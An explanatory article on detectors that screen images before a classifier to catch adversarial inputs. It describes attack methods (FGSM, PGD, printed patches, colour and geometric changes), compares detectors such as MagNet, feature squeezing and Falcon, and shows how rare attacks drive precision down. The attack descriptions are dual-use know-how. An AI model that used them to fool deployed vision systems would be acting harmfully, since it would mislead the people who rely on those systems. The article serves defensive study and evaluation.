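# Filters placed before an image classifier: catching adversarial images and wrongly rejecting clean ones

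## What a filter in front of an image classifier does

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign", usually with a confidence figure. An attacker can often get a wrong label by altering the picture, and the change may be too small for a person to notice. One kind of defence leaves the classifier unchanged and places a second program, the filter, in front of it. The filter scores each incoming image for signs of tampering and rejects those that score too high. The classifier labels the rest.

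An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make the classifier mislabel it. A clean image is one that nobody has altered for that purpose, though the classifier may still mislabel it. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), an early paper on such filters, counts mistakes on clean images as normal test errors and excludes them from its definition of an attack.

### Adversarial images and how people make them

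The usual example of an adversarial image is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's own scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

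The directions of those shifts come from the classifier's gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the classifier's error. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, J the classifier's error and ε the size of the shift. This method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It needs access to the internals of the classifier or a similar one. A similar one can work because an image that fools one network often fools others.

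According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such a small change matters because its effects across many pixels add up. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum increases by ε·m·n. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them. Researchers have disputed this explanation. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reviews a rival account, which attributes the problem to how the classifier's boundaries between labels tilt against the region where normal images lie.

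FGSM is one of five attacks that recur in work on filters. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, preprint, June 2026) describes a recent filter system trained and tested on all five.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, bringing the image back within a permitted range of the original after each step. It finds damaging changes that a single step misses, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

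A patch attack replaces only one part of a picture with a conspicuous pattern. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 classified the new photo as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions and rotations, so an attacker can use it without knowing the scene in advance.

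A functional attack applies one rule to the whole image. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of turning every red pixel light red. Because the change is uniform, edges and shading survive, and the colours can shift further than under pixel-by-pixel noise before anyone notices. Boughdiri and colleagues also use "functional" for changes to texture, material and context.

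Geometric attacks rotate, shift, scale or warp the picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that rotating and shifting images is enough to fool state-of-the-art classifiers, and that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst rotations and shifts.

These attacks change an image in very different ways. FGSM and PGD spread faint noise over it, a patch puts a large foreign object in one place, and a rotated photograph may contain nothing foreign. A filter that detects noise therefore has little to detect in a rotated photograph.

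### The path of one image

The filter gives each incoming image a score, which is higher the more suspicious the image looks. Often, a neural network called a discriminator computes this score. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes artificial images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

The filter then compares the score with a threshold that the operator set beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the filter rejects the image and the system returns no label. Otherwise the image goes to the classifier, which labels it. If s(x) is the score of image x, t is the threshold and f is the classifier, the system rejects x when s(x) > t and returns f(x) otherwise.

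The score measures different things in different filters. MagNet's score estimates how far an image lies from normal images. The network of Metzen and colleagues outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of an attack.

A filter is "in front of" a classifier in the sense that it can reject an image before anyone acts on the label, which is what matters for safety. The classifier may still run, partly or fully, before the filter decides. The detector network of Metzen and colleagues branches off from a middle layer of the classifier, so the classifier has already done part of its work when the detector produces a score. One of MagNet's detectors compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on a reconstructed copy. Such filters therefore do not necessarily save computing time.

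It is unclear whether AEGIS uses its first stage as a filter. The system has three stages: a discriminator, a test of how much predictions change when the image is flipped, blurred or otherwise lightly disturbed, and a final network that also reports its uncertainty. According to the abstract, the discriminator removes suspicious images before they reach the later stages. But the method section and the pseudocode run every image through all three stages, and the pseudocode has no step where the discriminator rejects an image. Boughdiri and colleagues report figures for the discriminator as a filter, but these don't show how a working AEGIS would route its images.

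### Four outcomes and three rates

An image is either clean or adversarial, and the filter either accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 images arrive, of which 80 are clean and 20 are adversarial, and that the filter rejects 22 of them:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 adversarial images | 18 (attack caught) | 2 (attack missed) |
| 80 clean images | 4 (clean image rejected) | 76 (clean image accepted) |

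Recall is the share of adversarial images that the filter rejects. Here it is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Some papers call it the detection rate or the true positive rate.

The false rejection rate is the share of clean images that the filter rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. It is the same as the false positive rate, because in this field a "positive" is an alarm.

Precision is the share of rejected images that are adversarial. The filter rejected 22 images and 18 of them were attacks, so its precision was about 82%.

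The false rejection rate is the share of clean images that the filter rejects. It is easily confused with the share of rejections that are wrong. In the example, the false rejection rate is 5%, but 4 of the 22 rejected images, or 18%, are clean. The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on how common attacks are, even if the filter stays the same.

A single accuracy figure for the filter would hide most of this. The filter sorted 94 of the 100 images correctly, but one that accepted every image would have sorted 80 correctly while stopping no attacks.

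The four outcomes describe the filter alone. The system as a whole can still succeed when the filter misses an attack, because the classifier may return the right label. It can also fail on a clean image that gets through, because the classifier may mislabel it. Meng's definition of a correct decision accounts for both cases. The system is correct on an adversarial image if it rejects the image or labels it as a human would, and on a clean image only if it returns the right label. By this definition, all four rejected clean images in the example are errors, including any that the classifier would have mislabelled.

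### What "semantic" means

Boughdiri and colleagues call their discriminator semantic. They describe earlier semantic methods as checking for inconsistent content, and other methods as checking for low-level traces of tampering. In the banana photograph, a check on pixel statistics might measure how sharply neighbouring values differ and compare that with normal photographs. A semantic check would examine the objects shown, which are a table, a banana, and a printed object that fits with neither.

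For AEGIS, the word describes an aim more than an established property. The discriminator learns from labelled examples to sort images into six categories, one for clean images and five for the attacks described above. That training doesn't require it to use content. Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, leave the content unchanged (the panda still looks like a panda), so if the discriminator separates those images from clean ones, it presumably uses traces in the pixels. The design partly allows for this, because Boughdiri and colleagues assign patches and changes of content to the discriminator and leave gradient attacks mainly to the second stage.

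### Why people add a filter instead of retraining the classifier

The main alternative to a filter is adversarial training, which generates adversarial images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It works to a degree. In early experiments on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. A classifier that withstands an attack is also more useful than a filter that detects one, because it still returns a label.

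Retraining a network on adversarial images takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to consider other defenses. Every round of training needs new attacks on the current version of the network, and stronger attacks take more steps per image. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), the researchers who introduced retraining on PGD images made their networks ten times larger and ran between 7 and 100 attack steps.

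Retraining a classifier on adversarial images also protects it best against the kind of attack that produced those images. Laidlaw and Feizi took a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes and cut its accuracy to 5.7% with attacks that included colour changes. Meng points out that a filter that learns from adversarial images has the same problem, because it too depends on the attacks that produced them. MagNet avoids this by learning only from clean images.

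The practical case for a filter is stronger, because an operator can add one without changing a classifier that already works or that belongs to somebody else. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a detector that works with any neural-network classifier and can be combined with other defences. A filter also raises an alarm, which a retrained classifier does not. Metzen and colleagues considered semi-autonomous machines, where an alarm could switch off autonomous operation, call in a human and warn that somebody may be tampering with the system. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, distinguish defences that make the classifier label adversarial images correctly from those that reject the images before they reach it, and a system can use both.

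The idea spread quickly around 2017. Metzen and colleagues published their detector in February of that year, and in May *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) covered ten detection schemes from seven papers published in the preceding year.

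## How the filter scores an image

A threshold can separate clean images from adversarial ones only if the two groups get different scores, so a filter depends first on how it computes the score. Researchers have tried four main approaches: training a discriminator on known attacks, measuring how far an image departs from clean ones, disturbing the image to see whether the classifier's prediction changes, and checking whether the contents of the image fit together.

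Researchers use the AUROC to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false rejection rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score has 100%. Many papers also give the recall at a false rejection rate of 5%, where rejecting images at random would give a recall of 5%.

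### A discriminator trained on known attacks

The most direct approach is to train a network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The detector of Metzen and colleagues has a single output, the probability that an image is adversarial. The discriminator in AEGIS, which Boughdiri and colleagues call SemantiGAN, has six outputs, one for clean images and one for each of the five attacks it was trained on.

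SemantiGAN receives only the image, and neither the classifier nor its prediction plays any part in the score. The network turns the pixels into six raw numbers, z₁ to z₆. A function called softmax then turns these into six positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₆))

Each pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to category i.

The training images came from Tiny ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. It has 500 training photographs for each of 200 kinds of object, or 100,000 clean images in total. Boughdiri and colleagues generated 100,000 adversarial images from these photographs and labelled them by type of attack. They then trained the network for 100 passes through the data with a penalty of −log p for each image, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. The penalty is 0.01 when p is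 0.99 and rises to 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Boughdiri and colleagues also built a generator, as the "GAN" in the name suggests. But they describe training the discriminator as an ordinary classifier on labelled images, and they don't explain what the generator adds. The "semantic" categories are types of attack, so an FGSM image of a panda and an FGSM image of a bus get the same label.

A filter compares one number with its threshold, but SemantiGAN produces six probabilities, one for "clean" and one for each of five attacks. The filter could use the sum of the five attack probabilities, which equals 1 minus the probability of "clean", or the largest of the five. Suppose the network gives an image 0.20 for clean, 0.42 for FGSM, 0.35 for PGD and 0.01 for each of the other attacks. The sum is 0.80 and the largest value is 0.42. Boughdiri and colleagues report a threshold of 0.72 but do not specify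 which number it applies to. This threshold would reject the image under the sum and accept it under the largest value. The sum seems the better choice because PGD is a repeated FGSM, so a network may well split its probability between the two even when the image is clearly an attack.

Half of the training images were adversarial, and the filter's outputs reflect that mix, so whichever number it uses as a score is not the probability of an attack in real use.

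A discriminator of this type tends to miss attacks that differ from its training examples. SemantiGAN has no output for "some other attack", so its six probabilities sum to 1 even for an image altered in an unfamiliar way, and "clean" can get most of the total. A familiar attack at an unfamiliar strength can also cause errors. Meng describes an earlier detector that rejected many clean images after training on slight alterations and missed slight alterations after training on strong ones.

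It is harder to tell which of the five known attacks SemantiGAN misses, because Boughdiri and colleagues break down results by attack only for all three stages of AEGIS together. The full system's AUROC is 96.1% on FGSM, 94.2% on PGD, 91.0% on patches, 89.4% on functional attacks and 88.3% on geometric ones. For the discriminator alone, they report a single recall of 89.6% across attack types, which they also cite as evidence about patches. A breakdown for the discriminator would be useful because they describe it as particularly effective against patch, functional and geometric attacks, the three on which the whole system does worst.

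### Distance from clean images

MagNet (2017) avoids this dependence on known attacks by training only on clean images. It relies on the widely held belief that the images a classifier receives in practice fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, nearly all of which look like static. Meng expects an adversarial image to lie outside that region and uses its distance from the region as the score.

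MagNet estimates this distance with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Meng trained it to rebuild clean images with as little error as possible. Since it has only ever practised on clean images, it should rebuild them well and other images badly. The score is the size of the difference between the image x and its rebuilt copy ae(x):

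s(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

The number p determines how the score combines the errors at individual pixels. With p = 1, the score is the sum of the absolute errors. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which gives more weight to large errors. Suppose one copy is wrong by 0.01 at 100 pixels and another is wrong by 1 at a single pixel. Both score 1 with p = 1, but with p = 2 the first scores 0.1 and the second still scores 1. Meng found that one detector for each value of p was enough, and MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it.

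This score is poor at detecting faint attacks because an autoencoder reconstructs even clean images with some error, and a faint alteration may add very little to that error.

Meng therefore added a second score, which uses the classifier. MagNet runs the classifier on the image and on the rebuilt copy and compares the two lists of label probabilities, P and Q. The copy of a clean image is nearly identical to the original, so the two lists should nearly agree. With an adversarial image, Meng observed that the prediction can change a great deal even when the copy differs little from the original in its pixels. MagNet measures the disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each list with their average M:

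JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence between the two lists of probabilities is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when no label has a nonzero probability in both. For example, if a classifier with two labels gives an image the probabilities 0.90 and 0.10 and gives the copy 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.0005. If the copy instead gets 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is about 0.28.

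The divergence can miss changes when the classifier is very confident. When the raw output for one label far exceeds the others, softmax gives that label a probability close to 1. If this happens for the same label in both the image and the copy, the divergence is almost zero, even if their raw outputs differ. To fix this, Meng divided the raw outputs by a number T greater than 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With raw outputs of 10 and 0, ordinary softmax gives the first label 99.995%. With T = 10 it gives 73%, and a change in the raw outputs then shifts the probability more.

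Computing the divergence requires only the classifier's final outputs. Training the autoencoder doesn't involve the classifier, so one autoencoder can serve several classifiers. Meng found the divergence more sensitive than the reconstruction error on powerful attacks.

MagNet did much worse in later tests. In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (2026), Shen, Bi and colleagues tested it against ten attacks, with the filter set to reject 5% of clean images. On ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of adversarial images it caught ranged from 30% to 66%. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny colour photographs in ten categories, it caught 1.5% of the images made with a recent attack called DSA, fewer than the 5% that random rejection would catch. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival filter and ran MagNet with default settings, so careful tuning might raise these figures.

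Tuning may not fix a filter trained on too few kinds of clean images. In one experiment, the filters were trained on ten categories of ImageNet photographs and tested on all 1,000, and MagNet's recall fell to between 31% and 35%. A filter that measures distance from clean images needs a wide enough sample of them, or unfamiliar clean images will also look distant. The threshold must then rise to keep false rejections at 5%, which lets more attacks pass.

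Rotated photographs should also be hard to detect with distance scores, because they consist entirely of natural image content. Meng tested MagNet only against attacks that change pixel values, so the results do not show whether this is true.

### Stability of the prediction

MagNet's divergence score depends on how much the prediction changes when the image changes slightly. A filter can measure this without an autoencoder. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses two simple kinds of image processing. One reduces the number of shades in each colour channel, and the other smooths out differences between pixels.

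Reducing the number of shades can erase faint noise. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels for each colour value, and rounding to 32 levels merges each group of 8 neighbouring levels into one. The attack on the panda photograph moved each value by a single level, so by our calculation about seven in eight values would round to the same level as in the original image. If the prediction depended on that noise, it should change after rounding.

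The score is the L1 distance between the probabilities before and after squeezing, which means the sum of the absolute differences over all labels:

s(x) = Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The score runs from 0, when squeezing the image leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, to 2, when all the probability moves to other labels. The operator only has to choose the squeezers and the threshold, not train a network. Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and tested them on eleven attacks made without knowledge of the filter. They reported a recall of 98% on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false rejection rate of around 5%.

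Shen and colleagues got very different results for feature squeezing. At the same false rejection rate, its recall on CIFAR-10 was between 5% and 46%, depending on the attack. Recall was 5.6% for an attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW) that searches for very small changes, and Xu and colleagues had included attacks from that family in their own tests. The classifiers, attack settings and squeezer parameters may all have differed, so the two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that a recall figure for this type of filter may not carry over to a new setup. Feature squeezing is also known to be weak against alterations that survive the squeezing, and Shen and colleagues point to an attack whose alterations withstand common changes such as added noise and rotation.

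Falcon, a filter presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, adds noise tailored to each image. It is designed for organisations that buy image classification from a commercial service. These customers see the labels and confidence figures but have no access to the classifier's internals or its training data.

Falcon relies on adversarial images usually lying close to a boundary between two labels. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that works tends to stop just across the boundary, where a little extra noise can change the label again. Shen and colleagues show a photograph labelled "soccer" that kept its label until the noise reached an intensity of about 2.4. The classifier labelled the adversarial version "golf", and that label changed at an intensity of 0.1. Noise at any intensity between the two would expose the attack by changing the adversarial image's label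 but not the clean image's.

Falcon first rebuilds the image with an autoencoder that Shen and colleagues trained only on clean images. It uses the difference between the image and the copy as its noise pattern, n. In a clean image, this difference lies mostly in fine edges and textures that matter less to the label. In an adversarial image, it also includes part of the attacker's alteration. Random noise over the whole image would be a poor test, because it would also damage the parts of a clean image on which the label depends.

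A second, smaller network then reads n and outputs an intensity σ, and Falcon forms the noisy image x + σn. This network learned to minimise

L = 1/σ + 0.1 · ‖σn‖₂

The first term falls as the noise gets stronger, which helps expose attacks, while the second rises, which protects clean images. For a single image, the sum is smallest at σ = √(10/‖n‖₂) (our calculation), so an image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly should get a lower intensity. Because the formula doesn't include the classifier, Falcon can train without it, but Falcon also can't directly check that the chosen intensity falls in the useful range for a given classifier.

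Falcon then sends both versions of the image to the classifier and computes

score = Flag + (1 − Cos)

Flag is 1 if the noise changed the label and 0 otherwise. Cos is the cosine similarity between the classifier's lists of confidences before and after the noise. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when no label has a nonzero confidence in both. Suppose the classifier gives two labels confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 before the noise. If they become 0.6 and 0.4, the label stays the same and the score is about 0.11. If they become 0.3 and 0.7, the label changes and the score is about 1.51.

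The two parts of the score complement each other. On PGD images, the change in confidence alone had an AUROC of 100% to the nearest percent, compared with 85% for the label change alone. On CW images, the label change did better, with 94% compared with 89% for confidence. The combined score had an AUROC of 99% on PGD images and 96% on CW images.

Across four sets of images and ten attacks, Falcon caught between 85% and 99% of adversarial images while wrongly rejecting 5% of clean ones. When Shen and colleagues trained it on ten ImageNet categories and tested it on all 1,000, it caught between 80% and 86% of adversarial images, a much smaller drop than MagNet's.

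Shen and colleagues also tested Falcon on commercial services from Baidu, Tencent, AWS, Azure, Alibaba and Google. They summarise the result as a recall of about 80% at a false rejection rate of 5%. Recall across the six services and four attacks ranges from 78% to 96% and averages 87% (our arithmetic). Feature squeezing and MagNet did not exceed 60% in any of these tests. But the team used only 100 clean images, so a false rejection rate of 5% means five rejected images, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 11% (our arithmetic).

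Designing the noise also saves computation. Shen and colleagues compared Falcon with a method that adds plain random noise about a thousand times per image. On the commercial services, that method caught 59% to 76% of adversarial images and wrongly rejected 11% to 15% of clean ones. It took 700 seconds to check one image on Baidu's service, while Falcon needed two queries and 1.6 seconds.

Falcon assumes that adversarial images lie near a decision boundary. Its main weakness is patch attacks, which do not minimize the change to an image and so may not leave it near a boundary. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always work on patches, and they left physical attacks out of their main tests. Falcon's recall also falls when an attacker knows about the filter and designs the image to pass it.

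The second stage of AEGIS also measures stability. It makes ten disturbed copies of the image and computes five numbers from the classifier's responses to them. Two count how often the label changes and how often a copy's label differs from the majority label among the copies. Two more compare the classifier's internal values at an early and a middle layer, and the fifth measures how spread out the predictions are. The last stage of AEGIS uses these five numbers to assign the image to one of the six categories that SemantiGAN uses. Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained this last stage on clean images only, so it is unclear how it could learn to identify five kinds of attack.

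### Consistency of meaning

A large or conspicuous alteration may leave the prediction stable but still look wrong to a person, because the result makes no sense in the scene. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) turned this mismatch into a score. In its example, a network reads a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit sign, but the scene also contains a zebra crossing, which rarely appears next to a speed limit sign.

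This filter is designed for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, rather than classifiers, which give the whole picture one label. The detector first proposes regions that may contain an object. Another network then passes information between all the regions and the scene as a whole, and records how much each region's description changes as a result. The description and the record of changes together form the region's context profile.

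Li and colleagues then trained one autoencoder for each kind of object on profiles from clean scenes. The filter scores a region by how badly the autoencoder for the predicted label rebuilds the region's profile. If the object detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the autoencoder for speed limit signs receives a profile from a street crossing and should rebuild it badly. The calculation is the same as MagNet's reconstruction error, except that it uses a description of the scene instead of pixels and depends on the predicted label.

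Li and colleagues tested their filter on 1,000 stop signs altered with stickers. It caught 54% of them when it rejected 0.1% of clean regions, and 89% when it rejected 5%. A version of feature squeezing that they adapted for regions caught none of the signs at the 0.1% rate and 3% at the 5% rate. When they removed the record of changes from their own filter, leaving only the region's description, it caught 33% at the 0.1% rate and 83% at the 5% rate. The record therefore matters most when the operator can tolerate very few false rejections. Li and colleagues pasted the stickers into the images digitally, so the test leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and camera angle.

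The filter was weakest on attacks that make the object detector report an object where there is only background. When these attacks used faint digital noise, its AUROC was 87% on one set of images and 89% on another, compared with 94% or more for every other type of attack. It detected these false objects more easily when they overlapped a real one, because the overlap is itself inconsistent. A false label that suits its surroundings, such as "truck" for a car on a road, should also be hard to detect this way. The method also needs many examples of each kind of object. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for only 11 of the 80 kinds in one collection, because the others had too few profiles.

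A photograph with one label has no list of objects to compare. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead uses a CLIP-style model, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers of the same kind, so that a program can measure how well any text fits any image. The filter protects such a model when it works as a classifier, comparing a picture with phrases like "a photo of a ship" and choosing the best match.

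The filter compares the image with 70 other phrases, which cover animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The response to phrase i is the dot product tᵢ·z, where z is the model's vector for the image and tᵢ is its vector for the phrase, both scaled to length 1. The 70 responses measure how the image relates to many ideas, while an attacker who targets the classifier only aims to change which of the classifier's labels matches best.

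The filter computes 43 numbers from these responses. Most summarise the responses to each of the seven groups of phrases, for example by the average and the strongest response. Others measure whether similar phrases get similar responses. To compute these, Vashagh and Razavi-Far link each phrase to the phrases closest to it in meaning and add up the squared differences between the responses of linked phrases. Two numbers measure how far the responses lie from those that clean images produce, and two measure how much the results change when the filter slightly shifts, blurs or recolours the picture. A small network converts the 43 numbers into the score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on both clean and adversarial images, so this filter depends on attack examples, as SemantiGAN does.

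Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained and tested a separate filter for each of 45 combinations of three image sets, three versions of the image model and five attacks. The AUROC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose the matching filter, so these figures are closer to a best case. For the one attack that warps the picture, the AUROC was always above 99%, although geometric attacks were the hardest for AEGIS. None of the attacks used patches.

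Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried a much simpler score, the classifier's confidence in its top label, which requires no phrases and no training. On Tiny ImageNet, it had a higher AUROC than the 43 numbers in 6 of the 15 combinations. With one version of the image model, its AUROC on CW images was 99.5%, against 91.7% for the 43 numbers. But confidence is far less reliable. On another set of images, its AUROC for the same attack fell to 58%, little better than chance.

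It is also unclear how much of the filter's success comes from meaning. Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed groups of numbers in turn and measured recall in one setting, PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, at a false rejection rate of 5%. Recall was 74% with the summaries of the phrase groups alone. Adding the comparison of related phrases raised it to 84%, while adding the two measures of stability instead raised it to 88%. All 43 numbers together reached 93%. The largest single gain came from disturbing the picture, the principle behind feature squeezing and Falcon. This step also takes the most computation, because the image model has to process three extra versions of each picture. The full filter took 29 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 6 for the confidence score.

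### What each score requires

Operators often choose a score based on what they have available. Producing attack examples takes computation and often requires access to a classifier's internals. A score that needs only the classifier's outputs works with a commercial service, but each extra run adds delay and may increase the bill. The table counts runs of the protected model beyond the one that labels the image. It excludes the filter's own networks, which are often smaller.

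| Score | Source | Attack examples for training | Access to the protected model when scoring | Extra runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemantiGAN | Boughdiri and colleagues | Yes, 100,000 | None | 0 |
| MagNet, reconstruction error | Meng | No | None | 0 |
| MagNet, divergence | Meng | No | Final outputs | 1 |
| Feature squeezing | Xu and colleagues | No | Label probabilities | 3, as Shen and colleagues ran it |
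| Falcon | Shen and colleagues | No | Labels and confidence figures | 1 |
| Context inconsistency | Li and colleagues | No | Internal values for each region | 0 |
| Prompt-response profile | Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Yes | Image and text encoders | 3 |

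## Precision, recall and false rejection depend on how common attacks are

Whatever score a filter uses, its threshold determines its recall and false rejection rate. Neither changes just because attacks become rarer, since recall counts only adversarial images and the false rejection rate counts only clean ones. Precision also depends on what share of the incoming images are adversarial. A filter whose rejections are almost all correct in a laboratory test can therefore reject almost only clean images in use, even with the same network and threshold.

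### The formula for precision

Let π be the attack share, meaning the fraction of incoming images that are adversarial, R the recall and F the false rejection rate. Out of N images, πN are adversarial, and the filter rejects πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are clean, and the filter rejects (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the first group of rejections divided by all rejections, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

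In the earlier example of 100 images, π was 20%, R was 90% and F was 5%. The formula gives a precision of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, as before. If 1% of images were attacks, the same filter would have a precision of 15%.

The formula is easier to reason about in terms of odds. The odds that a rejected image is adversarial are

π/(1 − π) × R/F

The first factor depends on the traffic and the second on the filter. In the example R/F is 18, so a rejection multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If the odds started at 1 to 4, they become 18 to 4 and the rejected image is probably an attack, but if they started at 1 to 99, they become 18 to 99 and the image is probably clean.

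The filter with the higher R/F therefore has the higher precision at every attack share. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, reports that the share of bad citations changes its tools' precision but not their ranking. When 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged were bad.

R and F are averages, and they hold only for images like those in the test. R falls if attackers switch to attacks that the filter catches less often, and F changes if the clean images become more unusual. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied programs that look for signs of an attacker taking over an AI agent. The mix of harmless cases affected precision as much as the rarity of attacks did, because several detectors raised more false alarms on harmless cases that resembled attacks.

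### AEGIS's three rates and its test set

Boughdiri and colleagues report a precision of 93.4%, a recall of 89.6% and a false rejection rate of 3.8% for SemantiGAN, the discriminator in AEGIS, at a threshold of 0.72. The formula links these three rates to the attack share, so we can check them against the share of attacks among the test images. The calculations below are ours.

The test set contains 10,000 clean images and 50,000 adversarial ones. A recall of 89.6% means 44,800 correct rejections, and a false rejection rate of 3.8% means 380 wrong ones. Precision should then be 44,800 out of 45,180, or 99.2%. The validation set, which Boughdiri and colleagues used for tuning, has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so the same rates give a precision of 95.9%. At these rates, precision is 93.4% only if adversarial images make up about 37.5% of the set. Rounding in the published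 rates could move that share between 37% and 38%, but neither set has a mix close to it.

The apparent mismatch between the published rates could have several innocent explanations. Boughdiri and colleagues write that they average precision and recall over categories, and SemantiGAN has six. Such an average counts an FGSM image labeled as PGD as an error, although a filter would be right to reject it. Suppose that 93.4% and 89.6% are averages over the five attack categories and that the errors fall evenly among them. On the test set, the filter would then reject about 95.2% of adversarial images, and 99.2% of its rejections would be correct. All three published rates would be consistent, and the filter would catch more adversarial images than its stated recall suggests.

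Boughdiri and colleagues may instead have averaged the precision of rejections with the equivalent figure for acceptances. On an equal mix this gives 93.1%, which is close to the published precision but doesn't match it. They may also have measured precision on a different set of images or at a different threshold from the other two rates. Or they may have miscalculated. On an equal mix, the formula divides 0.896 by 0.934, and 0.934 has the same digits as the published precision, though that could easily be chance.

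The discrepancy matters little for what follows, because when 1% of images are attacks, precision is 19% with a recall of 89.6% and 20% with a recall of 95.2%.

### What an operator would see

Suppose a filter with AEGIS's published recall and false rejection rate receives 100,000 images a day. The table shows our calculations of what it would do when different shares of those images are adversarial.

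| Attack share | Adversarial images | Adversarial images rejected | Clean images rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 44,800 | 1,900 | 95.9% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,960 | 3,420 | 72.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 896 | 3,762 | 19.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 3,796 | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 3,800 | 0.2% |

When 1% of incoming images are attacks, the filter rejects about four clean images for every attack it catches. At 0.1%, it rejects 42. Precision falls below one half when attacks make up less than about 4% of incoming images.

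The filter would reject about 3,800 images a day with no attacks and about 3,886 with 100 attacks a day. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 60 in either direction, so the operator could not reliably tell from one day's total whether an attack was under way.

When 1% of images are adversarial, catching all of them would raise the filter's precision only from 19% to 21%, while halving the false rejection rate would raise it to 32%. For half of the rejections to be correct, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 3.8% to 0.9% when 1% of images are adversarial, and to 0.09% when 0.1% are.

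A filter with low precision can still be useful. At an attack share of 1%, it lets through 104 of the 1,000 adversarial images, which reduces the attack share among accepted images to about 0.1%. Whether that justifies rejecting 3,762 clean images depends on what happens to them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the bank responds by calling the customer back before a large payment, but may not be if it responds by blocking routine calls.

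The same work describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. To bring precision back to about 47% in the second case, the defence would have to wrongly intervene in only 0.1% of harmless interactions. Another option is to check only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. For an image filter, that could mean checking photographs submitted as proof of identity but not holiday pictures.

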